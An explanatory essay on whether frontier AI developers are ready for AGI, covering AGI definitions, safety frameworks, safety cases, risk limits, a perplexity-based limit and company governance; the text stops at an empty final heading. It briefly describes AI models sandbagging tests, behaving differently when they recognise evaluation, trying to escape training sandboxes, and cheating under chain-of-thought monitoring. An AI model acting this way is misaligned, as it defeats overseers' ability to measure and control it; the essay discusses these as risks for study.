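# Whether frontier AI developers are ready for artificial general intelligence, and who makes that judgement

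## What it means to say that no one is ready for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. It has no agreed test, and the companies that hope to build it define it differently. These companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers or frontier labs because they train the most capable general-purpose models. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote that no frontier lab was ready.

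When he resigned from OpenAI, Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He had worked there for more than six years, most recently as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising its executives and board. Fortune (2024) described the AGI Readiness team he led as working on policies to help both OpenAI and society prepare. Brundage credits that team and its predecessor, Policy Research, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, and with driving its first system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI disbanded the team as he left. Its economists moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, its other members went to various teams, and some projects passed to a Mission Alignment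 group that Josh Achiam was building.

Brundage added that he did not think his claim would be controversial among OpenAI's leadership. This is his account of their views, but he thanks Sam Altman, the chief executive, for comments on drafts, so Altman presumably had the chance to object. The post does not read as a grievance. Although Brundage complained of limits on what he could publish, he encouraged people to work at OpenAI and was considering its offer to fund his next venture. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a harsher version of the claim in August, when he told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails".

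Brundage used "ready for AGI" to mean "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". Safety depends partly on alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. It also depends on safeguards, measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and limiting who has access. Security includes protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the owner's restrictions. Deployment begins before public launch, when developers use new models for their own work, often before anyone outside knows the models exist. This internal deployment can also cause harm.

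### Ready now, and on track to be ready

Brundage distinguished between whether companies and the world are ready for AGI and whether they are on track to be ready when it matters. In 2024 hardly anyone thought that AGI existed yet, so an executive could agree that OpenAI was not ready for it without admitting to any failing. This may be why the claim caused so little argument inside the company.

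Whether a company is on track depends on how fast it prepares and how fast its models improve. A company with half its safeguards missing is on track if it will have the rest in place before a model makes them necessary. A company whose safety work is on schedule can still fall behind if the model arrives two years earlier than the schedule assumed. Judging whether a company is on track therefore always requires a forecast, whereas one missing safeguard is enough to show that it is unready today.

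According to Brundage, the outcome depends on how the culture of safety and security develops inside the companies, how regulation affects their incentives, how quickly capabilities improve, and how hard safety turns out to be. Culture matters because the law settles few of the decisions at a frontier developer and the staff make the rest. Brundage thought recent additions to OpenAI's board were a step in the right direction. Incentives matter because firms that cannot verify each other's precautions tend to assume that their rivals are cutting corners, which gives them a reason to do the same. The pace of capabilities and the difficulty of safety depend partly on the technology itself. Of these factors, a developer has firm control only over its own culture. Brundage did not say whether OpenAI or the world was on track, but he thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI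 policy for the rest of his career.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

"When it matters" suggests a particular moment, most obviously the arrival of AGI. To recognise that moment, someone needs a definition of AGI and the authority to apply it.

OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. Other developers approach the idea differently. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on what would count as AGI's arrival, reports that Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels of performance and generality and breaks general intelligence into ten cognitive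 dimensions. According to 吴, Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to its risks. A model that is superb at mathematics but mediocre at office work would probably fail the Charter's test, while DeepMind's scheme would give it an uneven profile.

For some years a good deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once it did. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that provision through its successive versions. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose for a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test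 is easier to check than the Charter's definition, but it measures earning power, and a system could meet it without being general.

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify a test for them to apply.

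Judging by public information, this arrangement no longer stands. In February 2026 the companies still described the definition and the process as unchanged. Then on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement, under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft's licence to its models and products, now non-exclusive, runs through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so Willison presents the end of the clause as an inference. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports it as a fact. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI, while Quartz (2026) says only that Microsoft need no longer assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know its obligations.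 The inference looks sound, because the published terms leave a panel nothing to decide. However, the April announcement does not mention the research methods, which the October agreement tied to the panel's verdict.

Less than five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had probably arrived. At the launch of the company's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. But OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch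 materials, and Brockman left it to users to decide, as Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* notes. Shortly before the launch, Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to dismissing it as marketing, according to 吴.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote more bluntly on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Nvidia's hardware had trained the model, and TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out his commercial interest. He had based his earlier declaration on a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

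The objections were mostly about method. The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark behind Astra's most striking score, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called Huang's post "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus thought that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Brundage. Those criteria are a proposal and have no more official standing than Brockman's impression.

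Astra's results do not show that it meets the Charter's definition of AGI either. The model scored 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step business workflows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it well below the place its predecessor had held on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. These results do not prove that Astra falls short of AGI, because the Charter's definition calls for a comparison with people across most economically valuable work, and no one, including Brockman, has made one.

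### Four questions in place of one

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, Marcus (2026) denied in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model's scores proved AGI, and also wrote, of the new risks it might bring, "I doubt the world is ready." The two judgements are consistent, because a model can be dangerous in one respect long before it is general. Deciding whether a model is AGI therefore does little to settle whether anyone is ready for it. It is more useful to ask who must be ready, for which capabilities, by when, and who judges whether they are.

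Both the developers and the institutions around them must be ready. Brundage distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating OpenAI. So a careful company could release a safe model when no one has planned for its effects on the labour market, and a well-prepared government could face a careless company. Brundage also expected that within a few years dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks. In that case, one company's good preparation would not protect anyone from the least prepared of the others.

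Astra shows why different capabilities need separate treatment. It scored 41.4 per cent on business workflows but 100 per cent on a test of building software exploits. OpenAI says that in testing it also found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's browser. OpenAI therefore classed Astra as its first model past the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and limited the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It did this without waiting for general agreement on AGI, which still doesn't exist. "Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the published policy that sets these thresholds and the action required at each.

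Brundage had reached a similar view by different reasoning. He called AGI an "overloaded phrase" that encourages overly binary thinking, and his team had been working on a scheme of levels. Different dangers also call for different preparations. Vetting users, for example, can help prevent cyberattacks but not job losses. However, a list of thresholds covers only the dangers someone thought to include, and some of the worst may come from combinations of abilities, such as hacking skill in a model that can also work for days unsupervised. A single date for AGI also has a political use. Brundage had come to believe that most policymakers will not act unless they see the situation as urgent, and "AGI is coming" conveys urgency better than a table of thresholds. But a date does little to help a developer decide what to do about its current model.

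When the capabilities are considered separately, each has its own deadline. A common way to track how fast these deadlines are approaching is to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated rate of success, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Extrapolating from these trends could fail badly if AI models began to build more capable successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form it involves no people. Developers can also delay the deadlines by deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. This is called pacing, and it has gained support among the people who would have to do it. On 30 November 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman wanted the labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required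 before each step up. Such a rule would replace the date with a condition, and someone would have to judge whether a developer had met it.

Choosing who judges readiness is the hardest part, because the people who know most about a model tend to work for the company that sells it. A developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outsiders can test the model, but it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within the company and has access to its internal models, records or staff. Such an evaluator can learn more than other outsiders but depends more on the company's goodwill. Governments can compel disclosure where a law allows it.

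Brundage left OpenAI partly because he found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation from inside it, and because he thought the public was right to question policy ideas that come from industry. But he expected to lose some information about the most advanced systems by leaving. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to his Lawfare contributor page, *Miles Brundage*.

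## Standards by which readiness could be judged

Developers, researchers and campaigners have proposed at least six standards for deciding from the evidence whether a developer is ready. Some apply to a single model and others to the whole industry, so a developer can meet one standard and fail another on the same facts.

### Thresholds matched by safeguards

Most frontier developers have built their safety frameworks on a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, they will have certain safeguards working before they go further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) breaks this promise into two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The developer pairs them in advance. It might decide, for example, that once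 a model can guide a novice through most of the steps in making a pathogen, its filters must stop all but one in 10,000 dangerous requests.

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI want developers to justify each pairing by modelling how an ability could lead to harm and showing that the promised protection would keep the remaining risk tolerable. They also want a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If a developer cannot reach the required level of protection, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can.

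A developer can use thresholds without estimating how likely a catastrophe is. It can also put off paying for a safeguard until a model needs it, which probably helps explain why the companies like the approach.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI prepares for a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Three areas of capability qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, High includes a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical includes one that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

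The levels also differ in when the safeguards are due. OpenAI must have them in place before it deploys a High model, but a Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage from inside the company. OpenAI therefore had to act on an early warning about GPT-6 Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published about two weeks before the launch, reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI (2026) had confirmed in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

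Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological danger. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones that could do far more damage. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. Because each company sets its own thresholds, an outsider who knows that a model is below one company's threshold can infer little about how it would rate at another.

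The thresholds are often too vague to bind anyone. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define them with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without any measurable condition. Most of the policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so each could relax its standards because the others had. The field is young and some judgement is unavoidable, but at least some of the vagueness is a choice, since the same study found that a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every point would do much better than any developer does now.

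The safeguards take effect only if somebody detects the ability. A model that deliberately underperforms in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed. In 2025 OpenAI listed sandbagging, long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself as research categories, meaning dangers it wanted to study but did not yet track with formal thresholds.

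### Safety cases

Under a threshold policy, a developer may proceed as long as no test result crosses the threshold. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, because the developer must first argue that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The argument starts from a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet while we train it". The developer then explains why the claim should hold, for example because the model would have to break through several independent barriers, and gives evidence that each barrier works.

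OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evidence that would fit such a case. The company trains its models inside sandboxes, isolated computing environments that restrict what a model can do. Virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest existing models try to break out. However, the model being trained may become stronger than the models used in these tests. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 partly address this by recommending attacks on the sandboxes with versions of the new model saved partway through training.

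According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on one of three arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has that ability (control), or the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). Inability is the easiest to support and the first to fail as models improve. A developer must then show either that its safeguards would work against a capable model trying to defeat them, or that the model's good behaviour in tests reflects how it behaves elsewhere.

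On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that companies prepare a safety case before they begin frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, several senior leaders would review each case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the training run. The executives in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

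The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI describing safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The company doubted that it could make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needed a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release to outsiders.

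Under the September proposal, the people who write the case and the people who judge it work for the same company, and some of the judges want the run to go ahead. Someone who sets out to prove that a system is safe will also tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion. The individual vetoes partly address these problems, because a single doubter can stop a run. A written argument also helps, because if something goes wrong, a reader can find the premise that failed. That is much harder when the decision rested on an executive's overall impression. But the published guidelines do not appear to let any outsider examine the argument before the run begins.

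### A numerical limit on risk

A safety case concludes that a system is "acceptably" safe, and a numerical limit would define how safe that is. The developer states the highest probability it will accept of a given degree of harm over a given period, and goes ahead only if its estimate is lower. Stelling and colleagues favour such limits, following a risk management scheme that Campos and colleagues published in 2025 and based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. They argue that a developer without a stated limit still has one, but it is implied by the choice of safeguards and so is hard to criticise. A published limit also makes it obvious when a company loosens its standards.

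Aviation and nuclear power have used numerical risk targets for decades. American and European regulators expect makers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. To support a claim that a design meets such a target, engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate what combinations of failures would do.

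AI developers would find it hard to copy this. They have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and an AI model, unlike an aircraft, has no parts with known failure rates. They would have to base the estimate on expert judgement and models of how harm might unfold. A company that wanted to launch could choose assumptions that put its estimate just under the limit. Advocates of a numerical limit can reply that publishing the assumptions would let other people challenge them, and that some inputs, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request, can be measured now. Stelling and colleagues would also accept a limit in words if it set a measurable condition. All 12 developers they studied scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance.

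Even with perfect estimates, a limit for each company would not limit the risk from the industry. Suppose that five developers each carry a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that the risks are independent. These inputs are illustrative and do not estimate anyone's actual risk. A single developer gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 0.99, and all five do so with probability 0.99^5. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore:

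1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9 per cent

If five companies each run a 1 per cent risk a year, the industry's combined risk is nearly 5 per cent a year and, over ten years, 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. To keep the industry's risk to 1 per cent a year, each of the five would have to stay below about 0.2 per cent. Brundage expects dozens of companies to reach the frontier. If 30 did, and each ran a 1 per cent risk a year, the industry's risk would be about 26 per cent a year.

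The assumption of independence matters less than it may seem. Developers use similar methods and could share a blind spot, so they might fail in the same years. If they always did, the industry's yearly risk would fall to 1 per cent, but its ten-year risk would still be about 9.6 per cent. If no two ever failed in the same year, the yearly risk would be exactly 5 per cent, the maximum for five developers with a 1 per cent risk each. Competition is a more serious complication, because a race could push each company's risk above 1 per cent.

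Risks also add up across nuclear reactors. The world has more than 400, and if each exactly met the American benchmark, the chance of core damage somewhere would be about 4 per cent a year. Regulators can tolerate this partly because a reactor's containment building should keep most such accidents from harming the public. The 1 per cent in the AI example is the chance that every safeguard fails and the catastrophe happens. An industry-wide limit would also require someone to divide the permitted risk among the companies and reduce each share when a new company entered, which no developer could do alone.

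### Limits tied to understanding

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that doesn't require an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Developers would agree not to build models beyond a certain level of general ability until people could monitor and understand such models well enough. In an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026, he wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. On 22 November, he proposed the shared limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

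His proposed measure comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. To score it, researchers take text that it has not seen and look at the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the score is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

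Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and a lower score on either measure means better prediction. OpenAI puts the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is customary, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37 per cent. A later model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (47 per cent) began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

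Pachocki argues that improving this one number has repeatedly produced abilities that nobody planned. He expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the model would give the right token a probability of about a half, but says he does not know what they will be. A limit on perplexity could stop development before anyone had identified the threat, which a list of named dangers could not do.

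Pachocki thinks the matter is urgent because AI could soon speed up research on pretraining itself. In mathematics, AI went suddenly from helping occasionally to producing a stream of new results. He thinks a similar change could conceivably happen in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He also expects models in the next range to recognise tests more often, and existing methods of checking their alignment to work less well.

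Going further would require a concrete advance in monitoring. Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Pachocki's example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He does not specify a test, but researchers could set up misbehaviour and measure how much of it the new monitor catches.

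Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's public post of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the conditions for passing the first capability threshold to focus on monitorability, but they went further than Pachocki by also proposing limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

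These are two different requirements. A very good monitor might satisfy Pachocki's condition and still leave people dependent on a system whose plans they could not follow. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post on X in which Altman acknowledged the gap. He wrote that monitoring and alignment would set the pace at first, but that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

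Perplexity has serious faults as a measure, and Pachocki lists several himself. Companies use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, including the chain-of-thought reasoning that greatly increased what models can do. Nobody knows how low the score can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a small drop in perplexity would mean a large gain in intelligence, so equal drops would become more and more dangerous.

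The most consequential fault of perplexity as a measure is that it misses gains from later training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. He adds that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have distorted the early part of the graph. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's head of AI objects that different companies' scores are not directly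 comparable.

OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which answers part of this criticism. Perplexity also has an advantage over the obvious alternative, limits on computing power. thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, who was speaking in a personal capacity. He doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

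Checking compliance would be harder. OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without access to that code. Reuters noted that Pachocki had not said what the monitoring milestone was, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The post by Altman and Brockman did not fill these gaps, and Constantin observes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one did not. Until a limit is set, no developer can pass or fail this standard.

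### Scientific consensus and public consent

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. This would take the final judgement away from the developers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible.

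The two conditions require different evidence, because people might not want the technology even if every expert thought it safe. A judge could look for scientific agreement on safety in published research, surveys of experts or the findings of an international panel. Polls could give some indication of public support, but votes in elected legislatures would carry more authority.

OpenAI has long accepted part of the argument about consent. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for strong public oversight of how the most powerful systems are governed and deployed. In their November post, Altman and Brockman likewise left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But neither text makes public approval a condition of continuing the work, whereas the Superintelligence Statement would forbid it until the public approved.

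Both conditions are hard to apply. Scientists rarely agree completely, and the Statement sets no proportion that would count as broad agreement. A model built in California would affect people in Lagos and Jakarta, so even if a clear majority of Americans supported building it, most of the people affected would have no say. The prohibition could also prevent scientists from gathering the evidence they need to agree, because they may have to study a nearly as capable system to learn whether a very capable one can be controlled.

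Supporters can fairly answer the complaint about vagueness by saying that governments already decide on medicines and power stations after taking expert advice that some scientists dispute, and that an imprecise test is no reason to let the companies decide alone. The Statement concerns superintelligence, a narrower scope than its critics sometimes assume. A government could adopt it in full and still have no rule for a dangerous model well short of that level.

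### Learning through gradual release

OpenAI has long held that society prepares for AGI by using the AI systems that precede it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) proposed deploying successively more powerful systems and learning from each. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass laws, and would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right.

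Here the evidence is what happened when people used the developer's last model, including which harms appeared and how quickly the developer fixed them. The developer would also explain why the next model is a small enough step for those lessons to carry over. Tests before release are a poor substitute for some of this evidence, because no laboratory can reproduce what millions of users will try. Holding models back also has a drawback, because if a company keeps three generations to itself and then releases the fourth, society has to adapt to all of the progress at once.

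The argument assumes that mistakes will be small enough to survive and that capabilities will rise in small steps. On the first assumption, Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that this may not work for AI because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global. The release of a pathogen could cause such harm. Pachocki's account of sudden progress in mathematics counts against the second assumption, and it comes from the company that argued for gradual release.

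OpenAI had anticipated some of this. In its 2023 post, it warned that it would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift. A few months later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, it suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grew each year, which would keep each step small. A developer can also give a new model to a few vetted users before releasing it to the public. The developer still learns much of what it would from a wider release, and a mistake does less damage, although its staff will still have used the model before anyone outside the company.

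### Six verdicts on one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer has just trained a model and wants to release it to vetted customers and let it do research inside the company with little supervision. The model has reached the High level in cybersecurity but not the Critical level, and the safeguards required at High are working. The safety case for releasing it to vetted customers relies on monitors that performed well in trials. The safety case for internal research relies on alignment tests in which the model often recognised that it was being tested.

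The developer estimates its chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.5 per cent a year, below its limit of 1 per cent, while each of its four rivals is at exactly 1 per cent. The companies have agreed not to train past a log-perplexity of 0.70 until they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. None exists, and this model has reached 0.69. Experts disagree about whether anyone can safely build superintelligence, and most of the public would rather wait. The developer's previous model has been in use for six months without serious harm.

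| Standard | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds matched by safeguards | Ready for release | The safeguards required at the High level are working |
| Safety case | Ready for vetted customers, not for unsupervised research | The alignment tests may not show how the model behaves elsewhere |
| Numerical risk limit | The company passes and the industry fails | The company's risk is 0.5 per cent a year, and all five together run about 4.4 per cent |
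| Limit tied to understanding | Not ready | The model passed 0.70 before a better monitor existed |
| Consensus and consent | Not ready if the model counts as superintelligence, otherwise no verdict | Experts disagree and the public would rather wait |
| Gradual release | Ready for vetted customers, then a wider group | The previous model caused no serious harm |

The thresholds conflict most sharply with the perplexity limit, which is tied to understanding. Under the thresholds, the developer has done everything it promised and may release the model. But the perplexity limit required it to stop training before the model reached its present ability, and good safeguards at release do not undo that breach. A rise from 0.69 to 0.71 would be enough for the model to pass the limit, even if the additional training made it more dangerous.

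The safety case and gradual release both support giving the model to vetted customers, but if the monitors had never been tested, a reviewer of the safety case would refuse for lack of evidence. An advocate of gradual release might still go ahead, arguing that a developer finds out whether its monitors work by releasing the model to a small, closely watched group of users.

The developer cannot bring the industry within the numerical limit by itself. Even if it abandoned the model and cut its own risk to zero, its four rivals' combined risk would still be about 3.9 per cent a year.

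The verdicts also depend on whose evidence the judge accepts. The developer ran the capability tests, wrote the safety case, estimated its own risk, calculated its own perplexity and kept the record of how the previous model behaved. An outsider could establish only what experts and the public think without the developer's help.

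## How developers judge their own readiness

When a developer's tests suggest that a model is dangerous, someone inside the company has to decide what the result means, which safeguards are needed and whether work on the model can continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for this. In 2026 both companies held back models that their own staff considered dangerous, and both rewrote some of their rules.

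### The people who decide

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. According to OpenAI (2025), the group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, management can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, oversees the decisions.

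The advisers therefore cannot block a release. If management overruled them, the board committee would be the only body in this chain that could object, and it would rely largely on OpenAI's staff to understand the model. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines are stricter, since they let any one of several senior leaders veto a training run, but they do not cover releases.

OpenAI's management also gained some freedom over releases in April 2025. The company had previously said that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework let it consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A careless competitor can therefore lower the standard that OpenAI has to meet.

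Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in September 2023. Early versions provided for a responsible scaling officer, an executive who would make sure the company followed the policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, spreads the authority more widely. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counts among the new version's most important provisions the veto points on big advances in capability, held by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's because the Trust sits outside management, but Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

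The Trust's firmest power is over the board. Anthropic described this arrangement in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the Trust holds a special class of stock that elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They can remove the directors they elect but cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If they thought he was about to release an unsafe model, and their veto under the policy failed, they would have to persuade their directors to stop him or replace them, and the model could be released before they succeeded.

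Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. After a close reading of the relevant parts of the filing, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He thought the Trust looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, although Narasimhan comes from an industry where regulators must approve products before they can be sold.

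Each company also has a second document for legal compliance. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices meet requirements in California and the European Union, and Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's positions on legislation, complains that Anthropic's compliance document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the most consequential decisions about a new model may fall under Anthropic's other policy, which the company can rewrite at will.

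### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

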